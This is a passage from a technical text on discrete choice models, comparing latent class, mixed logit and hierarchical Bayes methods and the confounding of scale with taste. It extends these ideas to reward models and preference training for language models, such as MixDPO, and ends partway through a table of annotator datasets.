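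Because the data were ratings rather than choices, the results are only indirect evidence about logit models. The ratings version of a latent class logit is called a finite mixture. The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) error in each person's estimated coefficients for the 128 datasets with two or three groups.

| | All datasets | 5% random error | 35% random error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite mixture | 0.297 | 0.279 | 0.314 |
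| Hierarchical Bayes | 0.326 | 0.237 | 0.415 |
| Separate regression for each person | 0.784 | 0.396 | 1.173 |
| One regression for everyone | 1.134 | 1.143 | 1.125 |

The true coefficients had a standard deviation of 1.132. The single regression's error was about the same size because it gives everyone the average tastes. The finite mixture and hierarchical Bayes both had much smaller errors, and the overall difference between them, 0.029, fell just short of statistical significance. But hierarchical Bayes did better with precise ratings, and the finite mixture did better with noisy ones.

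The finite mixture assigns the same tastes to everyone in a class, but tastes within groups varied, with a standard deviation of 0.22 or 0.32. Even with perfect estimates of the group averages and everyone in the right group, its typical error would be about that large. Its actual errors were 0.26 and 0.33, so more precise ratings could not reduce them much.

Andrews and colleagues say it is not clear why hierarchical Bayes did worse with noisy ratings. One possible reason is that a single normal distribution shrinks estimates too little when groups are far apart. Suppose two equal-sized groups have average coefficients of 2 and −2, with a standard deviation of 0.3 within each. A normal distribution with the same overall variance has a standard deviation of about 2, so it barely shrinks anyone's estimate. If estimates based only on each person's own answers have a standard error of 0.5, the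 typical error is 0.49 with the normal distribution and 0.31 with two classes. If the standard error is 0.1, the normal distribution does better, with a typical error of 0.10 compared with 0.30 for two classes.

The simulation fits this explanation. The finite mixture had a lower error than hierarchical Bayes when the groups were far apart (0.306 against 0.383), but a higher one when they were close together (0.287 against 0.268). The evidence isn't conclusive, because the datasets with distant groups also had more random error in absolute terms. The shape of the variation within groups made no difference to any method, even when it was skewed and hierarchical Bayes assumed a normal distribution.

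### When a better fit means worse estimates

With 35% random error, a correct model should explain about 65% of the variance in the ratings. Hierarchical Bayes explained 68%, but the separate regressions explained 81%, so they must have fitted some of the random error. Each regression had 13 coefficients, so on average it fits 13/18 (72%) of the error variance with 18 ratings and 13/27 (48%) with 27.

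The resulting estimates had a typical error of 1.173, larger than the 1.125 that came from assuming everybody had the same tastes. The separate regressions also showed a warning sign of overfitting, because they fitted better with 18 ratings per person than with 27, although their coefficients were less accurate with 18.

The separate regressions also predicted eight further ratings from the same consumers less accurately than the finite mixture or hierarchical Bayes did, although they predicted each person's favorite of the eight about as well as the finite mixture. This matters because separate regressions were once standard practice. Andrews and colleagues cite a 1989 survey in which 54% of 1,062 commercial conjoint projects used least squares, and the typical respondent gave only 16 judgments.

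An earlier simulation by Marco Vriens, Michel Wedel and Tom Wilms found that finite mixtures predicted no better than separate regressions. But Vriens and colleagues fixed the number of classes at the true number of groups, whereas Andrews and colleagues used BIC to select it, which often gave more classes than there were groups. Andrews and colleagues think the extra classes improved the predictions by representing variation within groups.

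In a choice survey the analyst doesn't know how much of the variation is random, but repeated questions can set a limit on how accurate any model could be. If a person picks the first of two options with probability p, two independent answers agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². The best possible prediction is right with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is larger. If repeated answers agree a share A of the time, averaged over people and questions, then no model can predict new answers to those questions correctly more often than

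(1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2

The limit is 90% for 82% agreement and 80% for 68% agreement. If the limit is 80% and a model reproduces 95% of the answers used to fit it, the model has fitted noise. If people remember and repeat their first answers, A will be too high and the check too lenient.

### Why class-based estimates are compressed

Averaged over the datasets, the range was 3.24 for the true coefficients, 2.91 for the hierarchical Bayes estimates and 2.00 for the finite mixture estimates. Hierarchical Bayes narrows the range through shrinkage. The finite mixture narrows it further because its person-level estimates can't lie outside the range of the class coefficients.

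A method can therefore have the smallest typical error and still be wrong about the extremes. Suppose the quiet-car coefficients in one class of travelers have an average of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.3. About 5% of these travelers have coefficients above 2.5 and might pay for a premium version, but a latent class model would show none. Andrews and colleagues mention two business questions that depend on the range of tastes: how many customers barely respond to price, and how wide a product line should be. An estimated continuous distribution is a better basis for answering both than a histogram of class-based estimates.

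### Choices with few purchases per household

In *An Empirical Comparison of Logit Choice Models with Discrete versus Continuous Representations of Heterogeneity*, Andrews, Ainslie and Currim (2002) ran a similar simulation with supermarket purchases instead of ratings. The discrete and continuous models recovered household tastes and predicted held-out purchases about equally well, except that the continuous models did very poorly when households made few purchases. The continuous models still fitted the data better overall, so fit would have been a poor basis for choosing between them.

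*Multimodal preference heterogeneity in choice-based conjoint analysis* (Goeken, Kurz and Steiner, 2023) lists this study among those that compared a latent class logit with hierarchical Bayes or mixture-of-normals logits. The warning therefore probably applies to hierarchical Bayes as well as to mixed logits fitted by maximum likelihood. Yet Rossi and Allenby describe hierarchical Bayes as ideally suited to many marketing datasets, which usually contain few observations per customer.

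The two views are compatible because they involve different comparisons. Hierarchical Bayes handles sparse data better than estimating each customer separately, which is impossible after two purchases. A latent class logit also uses information from other customers, and it often has fewer parameters. With ten taste coefficients, three classes need 32 parameters, while a normal distribution with all its correlations needs 65. With only a few purchases per household, the spread of that distribution is hard to estimate, and the prior can determine much of the result, as the previous section showed.

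The standard of success also differs. In the coupon study from the previous section, data on a single purchase per household was enough to improve on a blanket coupon. A retailer can profit from a rough ranking of households by price sensitivity, even if the individual coefficients are far from their true values.

In the simulations reported in *Analyzing the capabilities of the HB logit model for choice-based conjoint analysis* (Hein, Kurz and Steiner, 2020), hierarchical Bayes stayed reliable for simple surveys even with noticeably fewer respondents or fewer questions per person. In complex surveys with many coefficients, it began to break down when more than one of three things was extreme: the number of attributes, the sample size or the number of questions per person. Whether each person has made enough choices therefore depends on the number of coefficients.

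Given enough data, tastes with several peaks seem to be a smaller problem than one might expect. Goeken and colleagues simulated choice surveys with distinct segments and estimated every model by Bayesian methods, so that estimation technique would not affect the comparison. Their main finding was that hierarchical Bayes with a single normal distribution was highly robust.

### Fit on real data

In Greene and Hensher's New Zealand road survey, the latent class logit had a log-likelihood of −3,533 with 23 parameters, and a mixed logit had −3,595 with seven. AIC favors the latent class model by 91 points. BIC favors it by 34 if the sample size is the number of drivers, but favors the mixed logit by 11 if the sample size is the number of answers.

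The comparison was also uneven because Greene and Hensher let every coefficient vary in the latent class model but only the three travel-time coefficients vary in the mixed logit. Differences in how drivers weigh cost or four-lane roads would therefore improve the fit of the latent class model but not of the mixed logit.

*A Comparison between Latent Class Model and Mixed Logit Model* (Shen, Sakata and Hashimoto, 2006) repeated the comparison with two surveys from Osaka, in which about 460 people each chose eight times among monorail, car and bus. The latent class logit fitted far better in both, with log-likelihoods of −1,955 against −2,321 and −1,714 against −2,391. But again only the time coefficients varied in the mixed logit. In one survey, the latent class model put 59% of people in a class with a constant of −18.6 for the car, so they almost never chose to drive. Much of the better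 fit may therefore come from people's attachment to one mode, which a mixed logit could also capture if its constants varied.

Hess and colleagues made a more even comparison using their Danish value-of-time survey. Both models allowed only the value of time to vary, and the mixed logit gave it a lognormal distribution. The two-class model fitted slightly better on average for all six trip purposes. It took a second or two to estimate, while the mixed logit took between 51 and 131 seconds. The researchers repeated each fit on ten random subsamples, drawn by person rather than by answer. The results barely changed, but each subsample contained about 80% of the respondents, so the subsamples overlapped heavily and were bound to give similar results.

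Researchers can also use models other than a single normal distribution or a few classes. Keane and Wasi (2013), in *Comparing Alternative Models of Heterogeneity in Consumer Choice Behavior*, compared several models on ten datasets. No model was always best, but three typically beat both the latent class logit and the mixed logit with normal tastes. These were a mixture of normals, a model that kept the normal distribution but fixed the sign of coefficients such as price, and the generalized multinomial logit, which multiplies all of a person's coefficients by a random scale.

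The generalized logit beat the mixture of normals on most of the ten datasets after a penalty for the number of parameters, because it fitted nearly as well with far fewer of them. *How to Model Consumer Heterogeneity?* (Keane and Wasi, 2016), by the same researchers, qualifies this result, since the mixture of normals was substantially better in two of its three new case studies. The paper also finds that tastes estimated from surveys and from actual purchases depart from normality in different ways, and it advises caution about using a survey to infer how tastes are distributed in a real market.

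### Prediction on real data

Better fit is weak evidence of better prediction, and fewer studies have tested prediction directly. Goeken and colleagues describe a 2017 comparison by Sudhir Voleti and colleagues on 11 choice surveys, which varied in the number of people, questions and attributes. A Dirichlet process mixture, which is a mixture of normals in which the data also determine the number of components, predicted held-out choices most accurately. Hierarchical Bayes with a single normal came second on average, ahead of the latent class logit and a mixture with a preset number of normals. Results were similar in an international survey about tires, where the Dirichlet process mixture was only slightly more accurate than the single normal.

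A single normal distribution is therefore a good benchmark for predicting choices in surveys. A more elaborate model should have to beat it on held-out data, and the gain is likely to be small.

### Different conclusions from the same answers

Two models can fit about equally well and still lead to different recommendations. Greene and Hensher calculated how each road type's share of drivers would change if travel time on that type of road rose by 50%.

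| | Single logit | Latent class logit | Mixed logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average value of an hour on two lanes | $2.52 | $3.58 | $7.36 |
| Two lanes, change in share (points) | −4.6 | −3.0 | −9.3 |
| Four lanes, no median | −4.8 | −6.3 | −10.8 |
| Four lanes, median | −5.1 | −4.0 | −13.9 |

Drivers respond to delays on the two-lane road three times as strongly in the mixed logit as in the latent class model. The models also give quite different probabilities for individual choices, but similar forecasts of how drivers respond to costs. Greene and Hensher found the comparison inconclusive.

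The mixed logit's distribution may explain part of the gap. It was triangular, from zero to twice the mean, which fixed its standard deviation at 41% of the mean. In the latent class model, the standard deviation of the value of an hour on two lanes is 69% of the mean. If drivers differ that much, the mixed logit can represent the wider spread only by raising the mean. The survey varied travel times by at most 20%, so it can't show which forecast is right.

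The latent class and mixed logit models agree better elsewhere. In the Danish survey, their average values of time differ by less than two kroner an hour for the five purposes other than shopping. In the Osaka surveys, the latent class model's class-weighted averages are about 2,020 and 2,240 yen an hour, compared with 2,040 and 1,930 in the mixed logit, despite the large differences in fit.

Simulations by Hess and colleagues show how assuming the wrong distribution for one coefficient can create false differences in another. Every simulated person had a cost coefficient of −1, while a quarter had a time coefficient of −1 and the rest had −0.5. A mixed logit with normal distributions estimated a standard deviation of 0.21 for the cost coefficient, with a t-ratio of nearly 10. An analyst would have wrongly concluded that people differ in how much they care about money. Across ten samples,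 the mixed logit estimated the average value of time correctly, but its estimates of the standard deviation of that value averaged 22 kroner, compared with a true figure of 13.

The discrete model produced the same error when it had too few classes. When the time coefficients followed a normal distribution, the model needed five or six values to avoid attributing part of the variation to cost. Before reporting that tastes for one attribute vary, analysts should check that the result holds with a more flexible distribution of tastes for the other attributes.

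A model's components need not be distinct groups, which matters to a company that plans to name its segments. In *Assessing Heterogeneity in Discrete Choice Models Using a Dirichlet Process Prior*, Kim, Menzefricke and Feinberg (2004) show that it can take six normal distributions to approximate a skewed distribution with only one peak. In data on liquid detergent purchases, they could reduce a large number of components to far fewer segments that would matter to a manager.

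### Two ways to hold out data

A validation test should imitate how the company will use the model. If the railway wants to send offers to existing customers, it should fit the model to each customer's earlier choices and predict the later ones, which tests the person-level estimates. In a survey with 12 questions, it might hold out the last two. With purchase records, it should hold out the most recent purchases, since otherwise the model would use future purchases to predict past ones.

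If the railway wants to forecast the behavior of new customers, it should set aside whole people, perhaps a fifth of the sample, and fit the model to the rest. It then predicts each new person's first choice from the population distribution alone, uses that choice to update the estimate of the person's tastes, predicts the second choice, and so on. For a latent class logit, the prediction after m choices is

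P(next choice) = Σ_q h_q P(next choice | β_q)

where h_q is the posterior membership probability given those m choices. For a mixed logit, the analyst averages over weighted draws of tastes instead, as for the person-level estimates in the previous section.

In the earlier railway example with hurried and thrifty travelers, the model predicts a 64% chance that a new customer will take the fast train. The prediction rises to 70% after the customer buys one fast ticket and to 78% after four. If the customer instead buys four slow tickets, it falls to 41%.

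The first prediction tests only whether the model gets the average shares right, while the later ones test the mixing distribution. For example, a model of indifferent annotators and a model of two opposed camps both give the first answer a 50% chance, but only the second predicts that annotators will repeat their answers.

The best score is usually the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual choice. A hit rate treats predictions of 51% and 99% as equally good if the option was chosen. The log scores over a new person's whole sequence add up to ln L_i, the panel log-likelihood from the earlier sections, so the analyst can calculate the total without scoring each choice separately. The separate scores still show how quickly each model's predictions improve as it uses more of a person's choices.

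### Why random splits mislead

Many analysts put a random 20% of all choices in the test set, so most people appear in both the training and test data. On the railway, a model given 16 of a customer's choices predicts the next one correctly about 71% of the time. For a new customer, it can do no better than predict the fast train, which is right 64% of the time. A random split would therefore exaggerate how well the model predicts new customers' choices. It would also favor models that memorize individuals, such as the separate regressions, which can't predict a new customer's choices at all.

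The split is also unreliable as a test on known people, because the amount of information about each person varies by chance. If everyone makes two choices, about 80% of the test choices come from someone whose other choice is in the training data. The other 20% come from people with no choices in the training data, so the average score mixes a test on known people with a test on new ones.

Treating test answers as independent can also make a comparison between models look more precise than it is. One person's answers resemble each other, so a thousand answers from 50 people contain less information than a thousand answers from different people. To compare two models, the analyst should calculate the difference in log score for each person and use the variation between people to find the standard error. If the average difference among 200 people is 0.05 and its standard deviation across people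 is 0.6, the standard error is about 0.04, which is too large to conclude that either model is better.

Analysts should keep the final test data out of every earlier decision, including the number of classes and the choice of prior. They can make those decisions by cross-validation within the training data, keeping each person's choices in the same fold. If the model will forecast the effects of new prices, some test questions should use prices outside the range in the training data. Holding out people alone does not test such forecasts, because the held-out people answered the same kinds of questions as everyone else.

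### A decision guide

The number of choices per person is a good place to start. The rough cutoffs below suit a model with five to ten taste coefficients, and a larger model needs more choices per person.

| Choices per person | First model to fit | Model to compare it with | Main test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Single logit with personal characteristics | Two classes, if the data identify them | New people |
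| 2 to 7 | Latent class logit with few classes | Mixed logit with one or two varying coefficients | New people, with updating |
| 8 to 20 | Hierarchical Bayes with one normal | Latent class logit | Later choices of known people |
| More than 20 | Hierarchical Bayes with one normal | Mixture of normals | Later choices of known people |

Knowledge about how tastes are likely to be distributed can change the choice of model. If some people ignore an attribute completely, or if people have opposite tastes, a latent class logit or a mixture of normals is a natural first model, even with many choices per person. A continuous distribution suits tastes that vary smoothly, such as willingness to pay for comfort. When theory fixes the sign of a coefficient, as it does for price, the distribution should allow only that sign.

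The choice of model also depends on its purpose. A company that needs a few product versions will find classes easier to use, even if tastes vary smoothly. For targeted offers, person-level estimates from hierarchical Bayes are usually better, provided they predict later choices. For forecasts about new customers, the test on new people should count for more than the table.

If two models predict held-out choices equally well but lead to different decisions, the analyst should report both forecasts and look for the question on which the models' predictions differ most. For the New Zealand roads, the analyst would ask drivers about trips that take 50% longer.

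## Separating taste from consistency and decision rules

Two classes in a latent class logit may want the same things and differ only in how consistently they choose. To see why, write the scale s separately in the logit formula:

P(i) = exp(s × β·xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(s × β·xⱼ)

Doubling s and halving every coefficient in β leaves the probabilities unchanged. Choices therefore reveal only the product s × β, which software reports as the taste coefficients.

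The table shows three classes of train travelers.

| | Consistent | Erratic | Hurried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient per euro | −0.20 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Coefficient per hour | −2.0 | −0.5 | −2.0 |
| Coefficient per change of train | −1.0 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Value of an hour | €10 | €10 | €40 |
| Value of avoiding a change | €5 | €5 | €5 |
| Would pay €15 to save one hour | 27% | 44% | 78% |
| Would pay €15 to save three hours | 95% | 68% | 99% |

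The consistent class's coefficients are all four times the erratic class's, so the two classes differ only in scale. The ratios between their coefficients are the same, which means they would make exactly the same trade-offs, whereas hurried travelers value an hour four times as much. An analyst who compared only the coefficients for an hour might wrongly conclude that consistent and hurried travelers agree about time and that erratic ones hardly care about it.

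Sawtooth Software's *Scale Constraints*, a help page for its latent class program, warns that the method sometimes forms segments that differ mainly in how consistently people choose. A railway has no reason to design a separate service for less consistent travelers, although it should expect them to respond less to a price cut.

### The generalized multinomial logit

Jordan Louviere and several colleagues have argued since the late 1990s that much of the variation in taste that analysts find is really variation in scale. Fiebig, Keane and colleagues (2007), in *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model*, a working paper published in final form in 2010, built a model that includes both. Person i's coefficients are

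βᵢ = sᵢb + γeᵢ + (1 − γ)sᵢeᵢ

Here b contains the average tastes, eᵢ is person i's normally distributed deviation from them, and sᵢ is the person's scale, which is lognormal with a mean of 1. The parameter γ, between 0 and 1, determines how strongly scale also multiplies the personal deviations. If sᵢ is 1 for everyone, this is a mixed logit with normal tastes. If eᵢ is zero for everyone, only scale varies, and everyone has the same ratios of coefficients.

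The researchers fitted these models to ten surveys about medical tests, mobile phones, pizza delivery, holidays and charge cards. In all ten, the best model by BIC and CAIC had random scale. It was the generalized logit in seven surveys and the scale-only model in three. In a survey about genetic tests, the log-likelihood was −3,717 for a single logit and −3,223 after adding one parameter for scale. A mixed logit with correlated normal tastes reached −2,500, but it had 66 more parameters than the single logit. Adding random scale to the mixed logit raised the log-likelihood by another 20 points.

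The generalized logit fitted better mainly because it could describe unusual people. In one pizza survey, 328 people each made 32 choices. About 7% always chose the pizza with fresher ingredients and 8% always chose the cheaper one, while others chose almost at random. The researchers used both models to predict what would happen if one of two identical services switched to fresh ingredients and charged $4 more. In the generalized logit, 8% of people would almost certainly choose that service and 5% would almost certainly avoid it. The mixed logit with normally distributed tastes put almost nobody in either group.

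Fiebig and colleagues also checked whether information criteria can detect random scale. They simulated 80 datasets, half with random scale and half without, and BIC classified 68 correctly. The datasets without random scale all had normally distributed tastes, so the test shows only that BIC can distinguish a normal distribution from a normal multiplied by a lognormal. The simulations didn't include a case where everyone had the same scale and tastes were skewed.

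### The case against separating them

Hess and Rose (2012), in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?*, tested this with a Danish survey in which 2,197 people chose between routes that differed in time and cost. They fitted five models with and without a lognormal random scale.

| Distribution of the time and cost coefficients | Log-likelihood without random scale | With random scale |
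|---|---|---|
| Same for everyone | −11,379 | −10,257 |
| Normal, uncorrelated | −9,664 | −9,367 |
| Normal, correlated | −9,654 | −9,347 |
| Lognormal, uncorrelated | −9,463 | −9,326 |
| Lognormal, correlated | −9,327 | −9,324 |

Adding random scale, which lets consistency vary between people, improves the log-likelihood by about 300 points when tastes are normal but by only 3 when they are correlated lognormal. The product of two lognormal variables is itself lognormal, so the correlated lognormal models with and without random scale are the same, apart from simulation error and a redundant parameter. The gain of 300 therefore came at least partly from replacing the normal distribution with a more flexible one, which makes it weaker evidence that people differ in consistency than its size suggests.

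The lognormal rows also show why the data can't distinguish differences in consistency from differences in taste. If the analyst starts with uncorrelated tastes, adding a random scale gives practically the same fit as adding a correlation between the time and cost coefficients. People with a large time coefficient tend to have a large cost coefficient as well. They may choose more consistently than others, or they may have a stronger dislike of both waiting and paying.

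A scale-only model can be badly wrong even when it fits much better than a single logit. In the first row, it gains 1,121 points with one parameter, but it estimates the value of an hour at 9 kroner, compared with 38 in the single logit. The model assumes that everyone values time equally, so it treats all differences between people as differences in scale.

Hess and Train (2017), in *Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models*, extend the argument to any number of coefficients. Suppose people who respond to rebates on efficient appliances also respond to cheap loans, and the estimated correlation between the two coefficients is 0.3. Differences in scale and a general liking for financial incentives may both raise this correlation, while people who like rebates because they refuse to borrow may lower it, but only the total is observable. A fully correlated mixed logit has a separate correlation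 parameter for each pair of coefficients, whereas the usual generalized logit has a single parameter for all pairs, which captures whatever correlation exists.

Fiebig and colleagues did not apply scale to the constants for each option, because the estimates became unstable when they did. Scale by definition multiplies every part of utility that the analyst has modeled, so Hess and Train also object that a model with unscaled constants doesn't represent scale at all.

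Neither side denies that some people choose more consistently than others. The ten surveys are good evidence that a normal distribution fits extreme and erratic people poorly and that one additional parameter can correct much of the problem, but they don't show how much of the variation comes from consistency. According to Hess and Train, an analyst can say at most that the data do not reject the correlation pattern that scale alone would produce. Even this requires comparing the generalized logit with a fully correlated mixed logit whose coefficients have the same individual distributions, and the test might fail to reject the pattern in a small survey only because the survey contains too little information.

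Separating taste from consistency takes information beyond the choices. Hess and Rose suggest linking scale to something observable, such as the complexity of the question, or adding a second measurement, such as how engaged the respondent was. But if older people answer less consistently and also care less about speed, a model that allows age to affect only scale will still mix up taste and consistency.

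### Scale-adjusted latent classes

Jay Magidson and Jeroen Vermunt's 2007 solution, the scale-adjusted latent class model, gives each person two memberships. One determines the person's tastes, β_c, and the other the person's scale, λ_d:

L_i = Σ_c Σ_d π_cd Π_t P(y_it | λ_d β_c)

The analyst sets one scale factor, λ, to 1. With three taste classes, two scale classes and ten attributes, the model has 30 taste coefficients, one free scale factor and five free shares. In this model, the consistent and erratic travelers would form one taste class instead of two. Magidson (2018) recommends replacing standard latent classes with a tree of scale-adjusted classes, partly because choosing the number of segments by BIC often gives too many to interpret.

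Hess and Train point out that this model is a six-class logit with restrictions, since every combination of taste and scale has its own coefficients. It will usually fit better than three ordinary classes, but only because it is more flexible. Comparing it with six unrestricted classes, which need 65 parameters instead of 36, is more informative. If the restricted model predicts new people's choices equally well, proportional coefficients describe the data with fewer parameters. Even then, the erratic travelers might be people who care less about price, time and changes alike.

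Davis, Burton and Kragt (2016), in *Discrete choice models*, simulated 5,000 datasets in which one group weighed the attributes and the other chose at random, and found that an analyst could wrongly conclude that the groups had the same preferences and differed only in scale. When the scale factor λ is close to zero, any set of tastes gives almost equal probabilities for every option, so the random group's answers are compatible with the first group's tastes or with any others. Davis and colleagues recommend reporting every group's coefficients multiplied by its scale factor, which shows when a group's choices contain no evidence of any preference.

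### Ignored attributes and decision rules

Some respondents ignore an attribute, perhaps to save effort. Analysts often represent them with a class whose coefficient for that attribute is fixed at zero, and interpret the size of the class as the share of respondents who ignored it.

This share can be large even when nobody ignored any attribute. Suppose everyone likes comfortable trains, with coefficients that average 1 and have a standard deviation of 0.7. A model with one class at zero and another at 1.5 has the same mean and standard deviation if the zero class contains a third of the travelers. An analyst would report that a third of the travelers ignored comfort, when they only cared about it less than average. A better test lets tastes vary continuously among those who pay attention, then checks whether the data still support a separate class at zero. Offering a few very large differences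 in comfort also helps, because only people who ignore comfort will fail to respond to them.

Other respondents may not add up weighted attributes. A traveler might reject every ticket above €50 and take the fastest of the rest. Some latent class models therefore give each class a different decision rule. These models often fit much better than a logit with one rule and seem to reveal large groups of people who decide in different ways, but their classes usually differ in coefficients as well as rules. A respondent may therefore be placed in a class because its coefficients fit their choices, whether or not they use its rule.

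*What is really uncovered by mixing different model structures* (Hancock and Hess, 2021) used model averaging to check for this. The analyst estimates each candidate model separately, then combines them with weights that depend on how well each performs. In a latent class model, by contrast, the analyst estimates the classes together, so each class can fit the people whom the others fit badly. On simulated data, model averaging accurately recovered the processes that generated the choices.

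Hancock and Hess then applied it to two surveys. In the first, the apparent differences in process shrank considerably. The second showed clear evidence of differences in both tastes and decision rules. They conclude that differences in taste could be the main reason latent classes with several decision rules fit so well. Two surveys can't establish how common real differences in process are, but they do show that a better fit doesn't prove such differences exist.

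In the pizza survey, a person who always picks the fresher pizza may follow a rule of looking only at ingredients, or may weigh every attribute but give ingredients a very large weight. The survey's answers can't distinguish these explanations, but offering the less fresh pizza at a tenth of the price might.

### Scale in reward models

Reward models have the same ambiguity. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that gives each response an average reward and a standard deviation. Multiplying all the averages and standard deviations by the same number leaves every comparison unchanged. The Bradley-Terry model holds the noise constant, so it can represent disagreement between annotators only by shrinking the difference in reward.

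To address this, Fang and colleagues propose also measuring whether each response clears a low and a high quality threshold. If a response's reward is normally distributed and it clears the low threshold 84% of the time and the high one 50% of the time, its average reward equals the high threshold and its standard deviation equals the distance between the two thresholds. They prove that two thresholds are always enough. In their experiments, however, the threshold labels came from other reward models or from language-model judges, so the scale depends on those models as well as on the annotators.

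Scale can also vary between questions, because some differences are harder to notice than others. A 50% split may mean that two responses are equally good, or that one contains an error few annotators spotted. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, shows that comparisons alone can't distinguish the two cases. Equally low attention to every pair shrinks the estimated rewards but preserves their order, while attention that varies between pairs can change the order. Suppose A is truly better than B, and B is better than C. Annotators prefer A to B 60% of the time and B to C 88% of the time, but they prefer A to C only 60% of the time because A's advantage over C is hard to see. The majority picks the better response in every pair, yet a Bradley-Terry model fitted to equal numbers of each comparison ranks B first because of its large win over C.

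### MixDPO and the direction of a preference

Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026), in *MixDPO*, brought random scale to language-model training. Their starting point is direct preference optimization, or DPO, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. A response's implied reward is the log of how much more probable the trained model makes it than the original model did. If Δ is the difference in implied reward between two responses, DPO sets the probability of preferring the first to

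1 / (1 + exp(−sΔ))

with the same preference strength s, often 0.1, for every comparison. MixDPO averages this formula over a lognormal or gamma distribution of s, and estimates that distribution along with the language model.

Imai and colleagues used three datasets: PRISM, with over 1,500 annotators; the English part of Community Alignment, which had 3,196 annotators across all languages; and Anthropic HH, with about 115. They trained two small models, Pythia-2.8B and Llama-3.2-1B. GPT-4-Turbo compared each trained model's responses with those of the same model before preference training, using 425 test prompts per dataset. The table shows how often GPT-4-Turbo preferred the trained model.

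| | DPO | MixDPO, lognormal | MixDPO, gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, Pythia | 51.1% | 59.6% | 62.3% |
| PRISM, Llama | 65.0% | 67.6% | 67.9% |
| Community Alignment, Pythia | 35.9% | 41.2% | 47.6% |
| Community Alignment, Llama | 70.7% | 70.8% | 67.5% |
| Anthropic HH, Pythia | 69.3% | 71.7% | 58.2% |
| Anthropic HH, Llama | 71.6% | 73.8% | 54.9% |

The lognormal version did at least as well as DPO in every row, while the gamma version had both the largest gain and the largest losses. The reported gain of 11.2 points on PRISM is not robust, since a second table in the appendix gives 58.7% for DPO and 64.0% for the gamma version in the same setting, a gain of only 5.3 points. In that table, a lognormal distribution with preset parameters scored 63.5% and one estimated from the data scored 61.0%, so the benefit did not depend on learning how much annotators differ. GPT-4-Turbo is also a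 single judge, so its verdicts can't show whether the responses suit people who disagree.

MixDPO can't represent annotators who prefer opposite responses. Since s is always positive, s × Δ has the same sign as Δ. If Δ is positive, the probability of preferring the first response is above 50% at every strength, and so is the average. Annotators in the model can be more or less decisive, but they all lean toward the same response. If half of the real annotators firmly prefer a blunt answer and half a gentle one, the best MixDPO can do is set Δ to zero and treat everyone as indifferent.

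We can test this restriction by asking annotators the same question twice. Suppose a share M of answers favors the more popular response. If everyone leans the same way, each person chooses that response with a probability between 50% and 100%. Two independent answers from the same person then agree at a rate of at most M, which is reached when some people are certain and the rest are indifferent. So if annotators repeat their own answers at a rate higher than M, some of them must prefer the less popular response. In the earlier example of annotators divided 60 to 40 over long responses, the majority share was 58% but people agreed with themselves 82% of the time, a combination that no distribution of positive strengths can produce.

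Imai and colleagues acknowledge that they model how strongly people respond to a shared idea of quality, not disagreement about what quality is. They still present the method as a way to preserve the range of values in human feedback. They cite McFadden and Train's approximation theorem in support of mixed logits, but the theorem doesn't cover one in which only a positive scale varies.

The MixDPO paper also interprets the estimated variance of s as a measure of how diverse a dataset's preferences are, since it fell quickly on Anthropic HH and more slowly on the other two datasets. But MixDPO averages over s for each comparison without using the annotator's identity, so it cannot distinguish differences between annotators from differences between questions. Letting s vary also reduces the penalty for confident wrong predictions, so a higher variance may partly reflect mislabeled or confusing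 comparisons.

The subgroup evidence for MixDPO also has a scale problem. On PRISM, it increased the average gap in log probability between preferred and rejected responses for groups defined by age, sex, education and employment. If a model already ranks most pairs correctly, multiplying all its implied rewards by 1.5 would also increase the gap for nearly every group, without changing which response it favors. The share of each group's comparisons that the model ranks correctly would be a better measure.

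### Checks before naming a class

1. Compare ratios of coefficients across classes, with their standard errors. Divide by a coefficient that every class estimates precisely, usually price. In the New Zealand road survey, class 1's coefficients are 1.7 times class 3's for time on a two-lane road, 2.5 times for tailgating and 0.6 times for cost, so scale alone can't explain the difference. A reward model's features usually have no names, so calculate both classes' reward differences for the same few hundred new pairs and plot one against the other. Points along a rising line through zero suggest a difference in scale. Many points where the two differences have opposite signs suggest that the classes prefer different responses.
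2. Fit a scale-only model as a rival, with the same number of classes, one shared set of coefficients and a scale factor for each class. With two classes and ten attributes it has 12 parameters, compared with 21 for an ordinary latent class logit. If the ordinary model doesn't predict new people's choices better, there is little evidence that the classes differ in taste. Check that no scale factor is close to zero, since nothing is then known about the tastes of that class.
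3. Repeat some questions to measure consistency directly. Under the logit, the consistent travelers in the first table should give the same answer twice 91% of the time when asked about paying €15 to save three hours, and the erratic ones 56% of the time. If the supposedly erratic travelers actually agree with themselves 85% of the time, and memory doesn't explain it, they are not erratic. They are probably choosing on something the analyst left out of the model, such as the departure time.

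## Applying the methods to annotators of language models

A developer who suspects that annotators want different things can train several reward models at once and estimate which annotators each one fits. The result is a latent class logit in which a neural network's score replaces the weighted sum of attributes. Suppose annotator i, answering prompt x_t on occasion t, preferred response y_t to response y′_t. If r_q is the reward model for class q, the likelihood of all this annotator's choices is

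L_i = Σ_q π_q Π_t 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_q(x_t, y_t) − r_q(x_t, y′_t))))

With train tickets in place of responses and a linear r_q, this is the model of hurried and thrifty travelers.

### What changes when the utility is a network

A network learns its attributes instead of taking them from an analyst's list, so a developer has to find out what each class prefers by looking at pairs of responses on which the classes disagree. If each class has its own network, the attributes also differ between classes.

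A class in a mixture reward model may also have millions or billions of parameters, while each class in the New Zealand road survey had seven. A network of that size can memorize the choices of whichever annotators are first assigned to it, so a wrong assignment can still appear to fit well.

Finally, Greene and Hensher designed their comparisons of travel times and tolls to separate tastes, but this is rare with language models. Developers usually sample two responses from a model, and the longer response is often also more polite. In that case, the data can't separate a taste for length from a taste for politeness, and the difference appears only later, when the trained model writes a response that is long but rude.

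### Which datasets link answers to people

The likelihood above needs several comparisons from each annotator and a record of who made them. The table covers the three datasets from the MixDPO study, the simulated data for EM-DPO, and two datasets that *MiCRo* (Shen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) used for a different kind of mixture. A dash marks a detail that an analyst should look up in the released files before fitting a model.

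| Dataset | Annotators | Comparisons per annotator | Answers linked to annotators | Panel model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic HH | about 115 | — | — | Only with identifiers, and few classes |
| PRISM | over 1,500 | — | Yes | Yes |
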